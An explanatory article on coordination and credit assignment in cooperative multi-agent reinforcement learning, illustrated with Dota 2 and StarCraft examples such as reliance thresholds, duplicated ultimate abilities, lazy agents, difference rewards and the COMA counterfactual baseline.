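# Coordination and credit assignment among game agents: when teammates rely on each other and when they fail to

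## What does it mean for a game agent to rely on a teammate?

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act as a team. Much of the research uses games, from two-player payoff tables to commercial video games, because games have exact scores and can be simulated many thousands of times. In most of these games, the agents choose at the same moment and cannot discuss their plans, so each must act on what it expects its teammates to do. Each must then learn from a result that all of them helped produce.

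Dota 2, a video game by the company Valve, packs both difficulties into a few seconds. Two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own set of abilities, and the strongest of these is the hero's ultimate. An ability that a hero has just used goes on cooldown, a waiting time before the hero can use it again, and for ultimates the wait is long. DOTAFire's *Black Hole*, a page in a fan database, gives the figures for one of them. The hero Enigma opens a vortex that drags in nearby enemies and disables them for up to four seconds, and then has to wait between 160 and 180 seconds, depending on the ability's level. (Valve changes such numbers when it updates the game.)

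Dota 2 players often open a team fight with an ultimate ability. Ravage, the hero Tidehunter's ultimate, damages and stuns every nearby enemy, and Sportskeeda's *Top 5 ultimate abilities in Dota 2 for team fights* describes starting fights as its usual purpose. Suppose Tidehunter walks into a group of enemies and uses it. If four teammates attack during the stun, the enemies can barely fight back and Tidehunter's team will probably win the fight. If the teammates stay where they are, the stun wears off and Tidehunter is alone among five opponents with its best ability already used.

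In Dota 2, each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, and the "fog of war" hides the rest. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) explains that teammates share this vision, so the five heroes on one side know nearly the same things about the enemy. But a hero such as Tidehunter cannot see what a teammate will do next. In OpenAI Five, the learning system that Berner and colleagues built for the game, the heroes also had no explicit communication channel for sharing their plans (OpenAI, 2018).

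### Rewards, policies and values

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through repeated interaction, without examples of correct play. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it has observed into an action or probabilities over actions. The immediate reward is a poor guide to which action is right, because an action with a low reward now may lead to a position from which much higher rewards follow, as Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) point out in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The agent therefore tries to maximize its return, the sum of its rewards over time. The value of an action is the return the agent can expect after taking it.

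Their textbook gives the example of a Mars rover that must return to its base. If it takes the short route down a steep slope, it has a 50% chance of arriving, for a reward of 10, and a 50% chance of falling off a cliff, for a reward of −10. The value of taking the slope is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0. A rover could learn this value by trying the slope often enough in simulation, because the chance of falling stays the same. The chance that a teammate will follow an attack, however, can change during training and differ between teammates.

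Most systems also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. OpenAI Five made 7.5 decisions per second, so a 160-second cooldown on an ultimate spans 1,200 decisions. During training, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997. A reward 1,200 steps away counts for about 9 per cent of its full value at the lower setting and about 70 per cent at the higher one. An agent trained at the lower setting therefore has little reason to save an ultimate for the next fight.

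### The standard model of a cooperative game

Researchers usually model a cooperative game as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, lists its parts. The model has a set of agents and a set of states, and each state describes the game completely at one moment. Each agent has its own actions and possible observations. A transition function gives the probability of each next state once all agents have acted, and an observation function gives the probability of what each agent then observes. A single reward function assigns one number to the state and the combined action. A horizon or a discount factor determines how far ahead rewards count.

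In each round the game is in some state, which no agent need see in full. All agents act at once, each on the basis of its own history of observations and actions. The state changes, every agent receives a private observation, and the whole team receives the same reward. A solution is a joint policy, meaning one local policy for each agent. If h₁, …, hₙ are the agents' histories, the probability of the combined action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) is

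π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ).

The multiplication makes reliance hard because each agent draws its action separately. Two agents' choices can fit together only through what the agents learned beforehand and what they have observed in the game. Tidehunter's teammates can respond to the stun only after they see it land, because they cannot observe the plan to use it.

If every agent could see the full state, the team could plan as a single decision-maker. Each agent could hold a copy of the best joint plan, look up the combined action for the current state and carry out its own part. With private observations, this method can fail, and the number of possible plans grows very quickly. Amato counts A^(O^H) deterministic policies for an agent with A actions, O observations and H steps. Two actions, two observations and five steps give 2^32 policies, about 4.3 billion,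 and a pair of such agents has 2^64 joint policies. In the worst case, the effort needed to find the best joint policy grows doubly exponentially, whereas for a single agent with a full view it grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In practice, learning methods are used to find good joint policies, rarely with proof that nothing better exists.

Dota 2 fits this model only if one treats the opposing team as part of the environment. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) classifies a contest between two teams as mixed, with cooperation inside each team and competition between them. A teammate that shares every reward has nothing to gain from betrayal, so trusting it means expecting it to do its part. It may still fail because it observed something else, learned a different habit or has its ability on cooldown.

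### The engage game

The payoff table defines the decision exactly for an illustrative game in which two heroes simultaneously choose whether to engage the enemy or hold back. If both engage, each gets 10. A hero who engages alone gets −10, and a hero who holds back gets 2 whatever the other does. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the hero who chooses the row.

| | Teammate engages | Teammate holds back |
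|---|---|---|
| **Engage** | 10, 10 | −10, 2 |
| **Hold back** | 2, −10 | 2, 2 |

If the teammate engages with probability p, a hero who engages gets 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average, and a hero who holds back gets 2. Engaging is better when 20p − 10 > 2, which means p > 0.6. At p = 0.5, engaging is worth 0 on average, the same as the rover's slope, so the hero does better by holding back.

In this sense, an agent trusts, or relies on, a teammate when it chooses an action that is worthwhile only if the teammate does its part, because it estimates that the teammate is likely enough to do so. The lowest probability that justifies this choice is the reliance threshold, which is 0.6 here. The definition involves an estimate and a choice, and doesn't depend on whether the agent has feelings or inner states.

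The same steps work for other payoffs. Write a for engaging together, b for engaging alone, c for holding back while the teammate engages, and d for holding back together. As long as joining a teammate's attack beats staying out of it (a > c) and attacking alone is worse than both staying out (d > b), relying on the teammate pays when

p > (d − b) / [(d − b) + (a − c)].

The term d − b is how much an agent loses by attacking if its teammate stays back, and a − c is how much it gains by attacking if the teammate comes. In the engage game these are 12 and 8, so the threshold is 12/20 = 0.6. If the payoff for a lone attack were −30 instead of −10, the threshold would rise to 32/40 = 0.8. Albrecht and colleagues discuss a well-known related game, the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can go for a stag together or each catch a hare alone. With their payoffs (4 for a shared stag, 0 for hunting it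 alone, 3 for taking a hare while the other hunts the stag, 2 if both take hares), the threshold is two thirds.

The engage game rewards each hero separately, while a Dec-POMDP has one reward for the whole team. Sharing the reward changes the result. If both heroes receive the average of their two payoffs, each gets −4 when only one attacks, and the formula gives (2 + 4) / [(2 + 4) + (10 + 4)] = 0.3. Holding back is no longer safe, because the hero who stays out shares the attacker's loss. A designer can therefore make agents more willing to rely on each other by having them share rewards, even if the agents are no more reliable than before.

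With the original payoffs, the game has two Nash equilibria in pure strategies, meaning outcomes where neither hero gains by switching alone. In one, both heroes engage, and in the other, both hold back. Game theorists commonly assume that players know the payoff table, but learning agents, as Albrecht and colleagues note, typically do not know even their own reward function and have to learn everything from results.

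An agent need not estimate p explicitly. Many learners store only a value for each of their own actions, and the value of engaging settles near the average of past results. If that value is 4, the agent acts as though p were 0.7, since 20 × 0.7 − 10 = 4. Other agents use a separate network to predict the teammate's action. Both kinds of estimate can be wrong. A hero who engages on an estimate of 0.7 when the true figure is 0.4 averages −2 instead of the 2 it would get by holding back, and the losses are easy to see. A hero who holds back from a teammate who would have followed nine times in ten gets 2 instead of an average of 8. The second mistake loses more, but the hero can't detect it from its results because it gets 2 every time.

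### What "independently trained" can mean

The value of p depends on how the two agents learned to play. The phrase "independently trained" is ambiguous about this, since it can describe agents that learn together in the same games, agents from separate training runs that have never played together, or copies of one network that act separately.

In independent learning, agents train at the same time, and each updates its own policy from its own experience. Each treats its teammates as part of the environment, as if p were fixed, like the danger of the cliff. But the teammate is learning too, so p changes, and old experience no longer reflects how the teammate behaves. This non-stationarity can make learning unstable. In a game like the engage game, it can also lead both agents to hold back permanently, because early in training each acts more or less at random and most attacks go unsupported.

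Reviewers differ on how much harm this does. Du and colleagues write that performance degrades when agents ignore the non-stationarity. Albrecht and colleagues report that independent learners are often competitive with more elaborate methods, though their own experiments include both a success and a failure. In the first, two independent learners on an 11-by-11 grid had to collect one item that a single agent could pick up and another that needed both agents at once. They found the best joint plan, and learned faster than a central controller because each learner had only 6 actions to try in each state, while the controller had 36 combinations. In the second, on a 5-by-5 grid with random starting positions, every item needed both agents. Independent learners failed to collect items reliably, but agents that also learned to predict each other's actions succeeded. The contrast is only suggestive,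 because the tasks differ in more than the need for a partner, and the learners used tables in the first and neural networks in the second. It is still consistent with the engage game, since an agent could earn something alone while it learned in the first task but not in the second.

Agents from separate training runs may each be excellent and still fail together. In a game where two players choose A or B, and each gets 10 if they match and 0 if they do not, one training run may settle on A and another on B. Each choice is a convention, one of several equally good ways of coordinating, which works only if all teammates follow it. An agent from either run scores 10 with its training partner but 0 with an agent from the other run, because what it correctly learned to expect from the first partner is wrong for the second. Researchers create this situation on purpose in cross-play, where they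 put agents from separate runs on one team.

Under parameter sharing, several agents act separately but run the same network, which learns from the experience of all of them. In the OpenAI system that Berner and colleagues describe, the five heroes ran copies of one network with identical parameters. Each copy had its own memory and an extra input indicating which hero it controlled. OpenAI's announcement called the system a team of five neural networks, which could suggest that the five were trained separately.

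Agents that are copies of each other can easily act alike but have trouble acting differently. In the engage game, two copies that observe the same thing and follow a fixed rule always make the same choice, so neither is ever left to attack alone. In their textbook, Albrecht and colleagues describe a task in which two agents must go to different landmarks. Copies with the same observations and a fixed rule head for the same landmark, and if they choose by coin toss, they still pick the same one half the time. The equivalent in a team fight is several heroes spending their ultimates on one enemy. Giving each copy its own number as an extra input should allow them to behave differently, but Albrecht and colleagues warn that in practice a single network may lack the capacity to represent several distinct strategies.

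### Training together, acting apart

The most common way to train a team is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which the learning algorithm may use every agent's information during training, but each agent acts only on its own observations during play. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), a set of test battles in the video game StarCraft II, gives the algorithm access to all agents' histories and the true state, but limits each finished policy to its own agent's history. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also distinguishes the algorithm from the agents, because the algorithm may have information that the agents lack.

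Amato traces the idea to work on team decisions in the 1950s and says that nobody seems to have defined it formally. Amato interprets it broadly to cover any information or coordination that agents have during learning but not during play, including parameter sharing.

A typical method trains a second network, the centralised critic, to estimate values from the whole team's observations. In the engage game, a critic with access to both heroes' actions could assign 10 to an attack that the teammate joined and −10 to one that it did not, whereas an independent learner would estimate only an average of the two. The critic is not used after training, so the hero has a better policy but must still act without knowing what its teammate is about to do.

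A single controller that kept directing all five heroes during play would need constant communication with each of them if the agents were physically apart. Even in a simulator, the number of possible action combinations is an obstacle. Berner and colleagues count 8,000 to 80,000 available actions for a hero at an average step, and five heroes with 8,000 each have more than 10^19 joint actions.

### One failed attack, three questions

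Suppose a hero engages, its teammate holds back, and the hero receives −10. When the hero decided, the right choice depended on its estimate of p and the threshold. If it had good grounds for putting p at 0.7, it chose correctly, even though such attacks fail three times in ten.

Learning from the −10 requires credit assignment, which means working out which agent's action, and at which moment, caused a reward. The hero's attack and the teammate's absence caused the loss together, and a single team reward makes their effects harder to separate. Albrecht and colleagues describe three agents that all try to lift an item, though one is too weak to contribute. When the item comes up, all three receive +1, so the weak agent's useless effort is rewarded as much as the others' work.

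Suppose the hero's teammates followed it in seven of ten earlier fights. The new failure lowers that rate to seven of eleven, or 0.64, and the hero should still engage next time. A second failure lowers it to seven of twelve, or 0.58, and the hero should hold back. This calculation treats all teammates as interchangeable. If the first ten fights were with other partners and both new failures came from this one, the hero has reason to stop relying on this teammate sooner, and much less reason to change how it plays with anyone else.

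## Why do teammates waste powerful abilities on the same target?

A hero in the engage game loses when it attacks and its teammate holds back, but teammates can also fail because both act. If two heroes see a weakened enemy and each uses its ultimate to kill it, one ultimate is wasted and the team has neither for the next fight.

### The ultimates game

In an illustrative game, two heroes with their ultimates ready face the same enemy. They choose at the same moment whether to fire, and one ultimate is enough to kill the enemy. The team gets 10 points if exactly one hero fires, 4 if both fire, because the second ultimate is wasted, and 0 if neither does, because the enemy escapes. Each hero receives the full team score as its reward.

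| | Teammate fires | Teammate holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Fire** | 4 | 10 |
| **Hold** | 10 | 0 |

Suppose the heroes run copies of one network and observe the same thing. Under a fixed rule they either both fire, for 4, or both hold, for 0. They can do better by acting at random. If each fires with probability q, exactly one fires with probability 2q(1 − q) and both fire with probability q², so the team's average reward is

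10 × 2q(1 − q) + 4q² = 20q − 16q².

The team's average reward is highest, at 6.25, when each hero independently fires with probability q = 20/32 = 0.625. Both heroes then fire 39% of the time (0.625²), wasting an ultimate. Neither fires 14% of the time, so the enemy escapes, and exactly one fires in the remaining 47%. If the heroes agree on a tie-breaker, even an arbitrary one such as "the hero with the lower number fires", the team earns 10 every time.

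In this game, a hero that holds its fire is relying on its teammate. If the teammate fires with probability p, holding is worth 10p and firing is worth 10 − 6p, so the reliance threshold is again 0.625. When both heroes fire with that probability, each averages 6.25 whether it fires or holds, so neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

The loss depends on how much a duplicate shot wastes. If a double shot yields a reward of b instead of 4, the best random policy averages 100/(20 − b), which is 8.3 when b = 8 but only 5 when b = 0. A tie-breaker therefore matters more for ultimates than for ordinary attacks that a hero can repeat a second later.

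With b = 0 and the prize scaled to 1, this becomes the XOR game, in which two agents score only if they choose different actions. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a shared policy earns at most 0.5 in this game, however long it trains. Their permutation game extends this to n agents, who choose among n actions and score only if all their choices differ. Agents choosing at random succeed with probability n!/nⁿ, which is 22% for three agents and less than 4% for five.

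### Fixed roles

Agents that learn separately can settle into roles by chance. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) studied two learners with two actions each, who earned 10 for two of the combinations and 0 for the others. If both kept choosing at random, each would value its two actions at about 5 and have no reason to prefer one. When the learners gradually favoured whichever action had the higher estimate, chance differences grew and the pair soon coordinated. Over 100 trials, they reached each solution about half the time. Which hero becomes the shooter is therefore a convention that can differ between training runs.

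Teammates that run copies of one network usually get their roles from an identity input. Fu and colleagues tested its effect in Bridge, a small grid game in which two agents must swap places across a bridge that they cannot cross at the same time. One has to wait, and both lose points for every step they spend away from their goals. A shared policy scored −0.64 without identities and −0.48 with them. Two separate networks also scored −0.48, which is the best possible result.

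On a StarCraft II map with five marines against six, adding agent identities raised the median win rate from 35% to 89%. On another map, with ten mixed units against twelve, the rate was about the same with identities (91%) as without (92%). Agents with separate networks won only 13% of battles on that second map, and Fu and colleagues suspect that the number of parameters was the problem. Win rates don't measure how much of the gain came from avoiding duplicated attacks. Identities may also help by making learning more stable. According to *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the updates of agents without identifiers become so alike that small disturbances reinforce each other.

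A fixed role fails when the hero that holds it is dead, too far away or on cooldown, because the teammate still holds its fire and the team gets 0. A benchmark can hide this weakness if every battle starts the same way. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that could observe only their own identity and the time step, so each agent in effect followed a script. On several maps of the original StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, these agents did as well as agents with normal observations, and they failed to learn any good policy on only four of the 14 maps. Ellis and colleagues then built a successor with random unit types and starting positions, and the scripted agents failed on every map in it.

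### Priority rules

A priority rule adapts to the situation. For example, a team might agree that whichever of two heroes is closer to the target fires, provided its ultimate is ready. The rule works only if both heroes agree on who should fire. If each believes it is closer, both fire, and if each believes the other is closer, neither does.

*Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (Schroeder de Witt, 2018) proposes one remedy, which is to base the rule only on facts that each agent knows its teammates also have. Agents that can reconstruct part of what their teammates see can apply the same rule to that part without sending messages. When they share too little, each agent can act on its own.

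How much information teammates share depends on the game. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, a unit sees the health, position and last action of each teammate in view. Only the training algorithm receives teammates' weapon cooldowns, so the unit has to infer who is ready to shoot.

Ellis and colleagues made a harder version in which only the first unit to spot an enemy can see that enemy for the rest of the battle, which makes it hard for the team to agree on who should shoot it. In battles of six units against five, the two learning algorithms they tested struggled to reach even modest win rates. When every unit could see the enemies in its range, the same algorithms came close to solving some of the maps. Giving each teammate an even chance of seeing an enemy helped little.

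### Choosing in sequence

Under an autoregressive policy, agents choose one after another, and each takes the earlier choices into account. For two heroes, the probability of a joint action becomes

π(a₁, a₂) = π₁(a₁) × π₂(a₂ | a₁),

where the second factor depends on what the first hero has chosen. Hero 1 can fire half the time at random, hero 2 does the opposite, and the team always earns 10. Fu and colleagues compared this method with separate policies in a permutation game for four agents, where 24 of the 256 joint actions score. Separate policies settled on one of the 24, while the autoregressive policy learned to use them all.

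The same method produced an unusual tactic in StarCraft II. Two marines stood still and took turns shooting at a single enemy that always walked towards whoever had just attacked it. The enemy went back and forth between them until it died, without getting close to either. Marines with independent policies kept moving to stay at a safe distance.

Choosing actions in sequence requires communication, because each agent must learn its predecessors' choices before it acts. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the standard decentralised setting and that training takes longer, particularly in large teams. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, raise a more basic objection. The agents need an order, and truly identical agents face the same coordination problem when deciding who goes first. This objection is weaker in a game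 that already numbers its players, since the numbers can set the order.

Coordination graphs don't use a fixed order. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) describes the team's value as a sum, with one term for each agent's action and one for each connected pair of actions. In the ultimates game, each shot adds 10 and the pair adds −16 if both heroes fire, for a total of 10 + 10 − 16 = 4. To find the best joint action, each hero sends its teammate the most it could add in response to each of the teammate's choices, which is 0 if the teammate fires and 10 if the teammate holds. Each hero then calculates that firing is worth 10 + 0 and holding is worth 0 + 10, so the tie remains.

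Suppose hero 1 is closer and its shot is worth 11. Hero 1 compares 11 for firing with 10 for holding, and fires. Hero 2 compares 10 for firing with 11 for holding, and holds. With the graph, a small difference in value is enough to divide the work clearly, but there must be some difference. The heroes also need to exchange messages during play, usually over several rounds before each action, as *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs* (2022) describes. A team of five has up to ten pairs to consider.

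### Random numbers

If two heroes are exactly alike, they can use random numbers to decide which one fires. Each hero draws its own number and announces it, and the one with the higher number fires. The draws must be separate because identical heroes would respond in the same way to a coin flip they both saw. If each hero draws ten random bits, they tie on average once in 1,024 attempts.

Patil and colleagues built this procedure into a neural network. At every time step, each agent draws a number between 0 and 1 and broadcasts it. The network then makes each agent ignore teammates with lower numbers, so the agent with the highest number attends only to the tasks, while the others also take account of the teammates ranked above them.

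In the XOR game and its three-player version, agents that used a ranking succeeded every time. Agents with ordinary shared policies succeeded 50% and 22% of the time, respectively, when they sampled their actions, and never when they always took the most probable one. Replacing the ranking with random noise inside the network brought no improvement, so the benefit comes from having an order that all the agents can work out.

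Learning to use the order is harder. With five agents, training failed even when Patil and colleagues added rewards to guide it, and agents trained in pairs never succeeded in a group of three. In a food-gathering task, removing the ranking made little difference, because the agents stood in different places and already had reasons to act differently. The same is true of many team fights, where two heroes rarely have the same position, health and abilities.

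### Watching for a teammate's cast

A hero can also wait to see whether its teammate uses an ability. In a blog post about OpenAI's 2018 announcement, Irpan noted that OpenAI Five's inputs appeared to include the cooldowns of every visible unit, including teammates. Abilities consume mana, so if a teammate has just lost mana and one of its cooldowns has gone up, it must have used an ability. The final system also had a layer that pooled part of the processed input across the five copies of the network. Each copy's input includes its hero's previous action, so this layer could pass information about a cast to the other copies.

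Teammates can waste abilities on the same target when each learns of the other's cast too late to react. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second, and OpenAI Five received its observations in bundles of four frames. The network then computed its response while the game ran for four more. Berner and colleagues calculate that OpenAI Five took five to eight frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds, to react to anything new. A hero that casts within 167 milliseconds of its teammate therefore cannot be reacting to that cast. For comparison, they cite a measured human reaction time of 250 milliseconds and expect it to be longer during a real game.

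Two teammates are likely to cast at nearly the same time because the same event often prompts both casts. When an enemy walks into range, two agents running copies of one network receive that information in the same update. If nothing else makes them choose differently, they both use their ultimates at the same step, and each sees the other's cast only after using its own.

Random waiting reduces the problem but delays the cast. If two heroes each pick a random moment within the next second and cancel if they see the other cast first, their moments still fall within the reaction delay of each other in 31% to 46% of cases, so both cast. Spreading the casts over four seconds cuts this to between 8% and 13%, but the enemy may have escaped by then. An agreed order works better. If each hero waits 267 milliseconds longer than the one before it, every hero has time to see an earlier cast before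 firing, and the last of five waits just over a second.

### Abilities that must land together

Holding fire is a mistake when the target can survive one ultimate but not two, because a lone shot then uses up an ultimate without getting the kill. As in the engage game, firing alone is the error, so a tie-breaker that permits only one shot guarantees failure. Agents must therefore judge how much health the target has left to know whether a second shot is wasteful or necessary.

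Watching teammates is more useful when one ability sets up another. A hero that needs 267 milliseconds to notice a teammate's four-second Black Hole still has more than 3.7 seconds to attack the trapped enemies.

StarCraft players use focus fire, in which several units attack one enemy until it dies, to stop it shooting as early as possible. If they overdo it, they commit overkill, which means dealing more damage than the kill requires. *Episodic Exploration for Deep Deterministic Policies* (2016) gives figures for the Wraith, a unit with 120 hit points whose shots do 20 damage, so six shots destroy one. If 15 Wraiths fire at the same enemy Wraith, they waste nine shots, and the units that fired them need nearly a second to reload.

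Simple focus fire is not enough to win. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* describes a script that sends the whole team against the nearest enemy until it dies, then against the next nearest. The script performed relatively poorly across the paper's maps.

Carion, Synnaeve and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of overkill most clearly, in *A Structured Prediction Approach for Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a central controller to assign targets in StarCraft: Brood War and compared three ways of turning its scores into assignments. The first gave each unit its highest-scoring target, whatever the other units were doing. The second capped the damage assigned to each enemy at that enemy's remaining health. The third kept the cap and added scores for pairs of targets, which let the controller learn to concentrate or spread its fire. The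 table shows the share of battles each version won, with the controller's units listed first.

| Battle | Best target for each unit | Damage cap | Cap and pair scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 v 10 Marines | 82% | 94% | 83% |
| 30 v 30 Marines | 36% | 74% | 6% |
| 15 v 17 Wraiths | 30% | 53% | 89% |
| 60 v 67 Wraiths | 13% | 33% | 72% |

The cap alone improved results in all four battles. For Wraiths, preventing overkill recovered only part of the loss, because the team also had to concentrate its fire. Wraiths fly through one another and the two armies soon overlap, so "attack the nearest enemy" no longer leads them to the same target. Marines block each other's way, and for them the pair scores made results worse in larger battles. Carion and colleagues had trained only on the 10 v 10 and 15 v 17 battles, so the larger ones also tested whether the learned pattern generalized.

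Duplicated effort also slowed the team in a search-and-rescue task, where five ambulances had to collect ten victims on a grid. Sending each ambulance to its highest-scoring victim took 12.3 steps on average. Forbidding two ambulances from going to the same victim cut this to 10.1, and adding the pair scores cut it to 9.4. The optimum was 7.2. In both tasks, one controller saw everything and gave all the orders. Agents acting separately would find it harder to avoid duplicating effort.

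No published study appears to count how often agents waste ultimates in a commercial game such as Dota 2. *HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes ability use among the measures for its StarCraft II scenarios, but frequent use isn't necessarily good use. *Mini Honor of Kings* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) adapts a popular mobile game in which heroes have skills with cooldowns. Its heroes all attack one dragon and score by the damage they do to it, so two skills used at once are usually both useful. Win rates don't measure waste either, since a strong enough team can waste several ultimates and still win.

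## How can an agent tell whether its own action earned the team's reward?

In the ultimates game, when two heroes fire at the same enemy, the team earns 4 points instead of 10, and each hero receives a reward of 4. Neither hero can tell from this reward that one shot was unnecessary, or that holding its own fire would have raised the team's score. This is the credit assignment problem. As Du and colleagues point out, agents can't tell from a shared reward alone which of them earned it and which were unhelpful at the time.

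### Noise from teammates

Suppose a hero has two ways to play a fight, and one of them adds 2 points to the team's score. Elsewhere on the map, four teammates each add either 0 or 10 points, with equal probability. The hero's reward then has a standard deviation of about 10, nearly all of it from the teammates. To measure the 2-point effect with a standard error of 1, the hero must try each option about 200 times. With only one such teammate, it would need about 50 tries of each. If the hero were rewarded only for the points it added itself, it could compare the options after trying each once.

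*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) describes the same problem in policy-gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a policy in the direction that seems to raise its reward. When all agents learn from the sum of everyone's rewards, the estimate of that direction becomes noisier as the team grows, which can slow learning.

An agent that sees only part of the game can also be rewarded for something a teammate did out of its sight. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever et al., 2017) calls such rewards spurious. For example, a hero walking back to base when a distant teammate makes a kill is rewarded as if the walking had earned it. With enough experience the effect averages out, because such kills are just as common when the hero does something else. But if the teammate is improving during training,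 a hero that has recently started walking back more often may credit the walking with the teammate's improvement.

### Lazy agents

An agent trained on a team reward can also learn to leave the work to its teammates. Sunehag and colleagues call this the "lazy agent" problem and illustrate it with two footballers who learn from the number of goals their team scores. Once one becomes the better scorer, the team does worse on average when the other shoots, so the weaker player learns not to shoot.

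Suppose the stronger player scores on 30% of its shots and the weaker player on 10%, and a pass reaches the stronger player 60% of the time. A pass produces 0.18 goals on average and a shot by the weaker player 0.1, so passing is the right choice for now. But if the weaker player always passes, it gets no more practice at shooting and may never learn to score 30% of the time. It still receives a reward when the team scores, whether or not it contributed.

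In small maze games, Sunehag and colleagues found that a single controller learning to direct two agents often used only one of them, because the other's exploration got in the way and lowered the team reward. In one task, Fetch, two agents carried items across a map, earning 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. If the map had only one corridor, where agents can block each other, one agent could become lazy and do little of the work, even with the value-decomposition method the paper introduced.

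Running both agents on one network helped, since each copy benefits from what the other learns. When the network also received each agent's role as an input, the pair learned the one-corridor task perfectly. Sharing a network caused problems in another task, where one agent earned ten times as much per apple as the other, so the network had to fit two different scales of reward.

### Difference rewards

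A difference reward compares what the team earned with what it would have earned if one agent had done something else. For agent i in state s,

Dᵢ = r(s, a) − r(s, (a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)),

where a is the combined action, a₋ᵢ is what the teammates did, and cᵢ is a default action for agent i. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a version that removes the agent from the team instead of giving it a default action. In the ultimates game, these amount to the same thing if the default is to hold.

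| | Team reward | Hero 1's difference reward | Hero 2's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both fire** | 4 | −6 | −6 |
| **Only hero 1 fires** | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Only hero 2 fires** | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Neither fires** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both fire, each hero scores 4 − 10 = −6, because the team would have earned 10 without that hero's shot. Both are penalized although only one shot was unnecessary, because the method holds the teammate's action fixed when calculating each hero's score. The two scores add up to −12 while the team earned 4, so difference rewards don't divide the team reward into shares.

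They do remove a lot of noise. In the earlier example, the points from the four distant teammates appear in both terms and cancel, leaving only the hero's contribution.

The second term is hard to calculate because it refers to a fight that never happened. A simulator can sometimes replay the moment with one action changed, but it needs a separate replay for each agent. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) note in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that StarCraft doesn't allow such exact replays. Someone must also choose the default action. If the default were to fire, heroes that fired together would each score 0, and a hero that held beside a firing teammate would score 10 − 4 = 6. Holding is better by 6 with either default, but a hero that took a positive reward as praise and a negative one as blame would draw different conclusions from each.

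### The counterfactual baseline

Foerster and colleagues' method, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients or COMA, needs neither replays nor a default action. It trains a centralised critic to estimate Q(s, a), the return the team can expect after the combined action a. It then calculates an advantage for each agent:

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | hᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ)).

The sum, called the counterfactual baseline, runs over every action a′ᵢ that agent i could have taken and weights each one by the probability that the agent's current policy would choose it. It estimates how the team would do on average if agent i chose again and its teammates' actions stayed the same. A positive advantage makes the action agent i took more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

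Suppose both heroes fire half the time. If the teammate fires, the baseline is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, so a hero's advantage is 4 − 7 = −3 for firing and 10 − 7 = +3 for holding. If the teammate holds, the baseline is 5, and the advantages are +5 for firing and −5 for holding.

Averaged over the teammate's two choices, firing has an advantage of +1 and holding −1, so both heroes shift towards firing. If they share one policy and can't take different roles, they continue until each fires 62.5% of the time. This is the best random policy for identical heroes, but it still often wastes an ultimate. COMA credits each hero accurately in every fight but gives the pair no way to decide which of them should fire. Heroes with separate policies can still settle into roles by chance.

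The main benefit of COMA's baseline is a less noisy gradient estimate. For a hero that fires half the time and learns by adjusting its log-odds of firing, the variance of the estimate from one fight is 13.25 with the raw team reward and 4 with COMA's baseline. Subtracting the average team reward, 6, gives 4.25, which is nearly as good. The difference between the two baselines grows with more teammates, because COMA's baseline can remove the variation that depends on their actions in that moment, while a fixed average can't remove any of the variation they cause.

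Foerster and colleagues also kept the calculation small. Their critic takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs one value for each action the agent could take. For five agents with ten actions each, the critic needs ten outputs instead of 100,000.

### Why better credit can leave a bad habit in place

Difference rewards and COMA both subtract a quantity that doesn't depend on what the agent itself did. Call this quantity b. For any two actions x and y, beside the same teammates' actions,

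[Q(x, a₋ᵢ) − b] − [Q(y, a₋ᵢ) − b] = Q(x, a₋ᵢ) − Q(y, a₋ᵢ).

The subtraction doesn't change the difference between the two actions, even after averaging over everything the teammates might do. An agent therefore prefers the same action with or without the subtraction, as long as its teammates' behaviour is taken as given.

Foerster and colleagues prove the corresponding result for policy gradients. The baseline's average contribution to the gradient is

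Σ πᵢ(aᵢ) ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ) b = b ∇Σ πᵢ(aᵢ) = b ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities of an agent's actions always add up to 1. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* states the general rule: a baseline can be anything that is independent of the agent's action.

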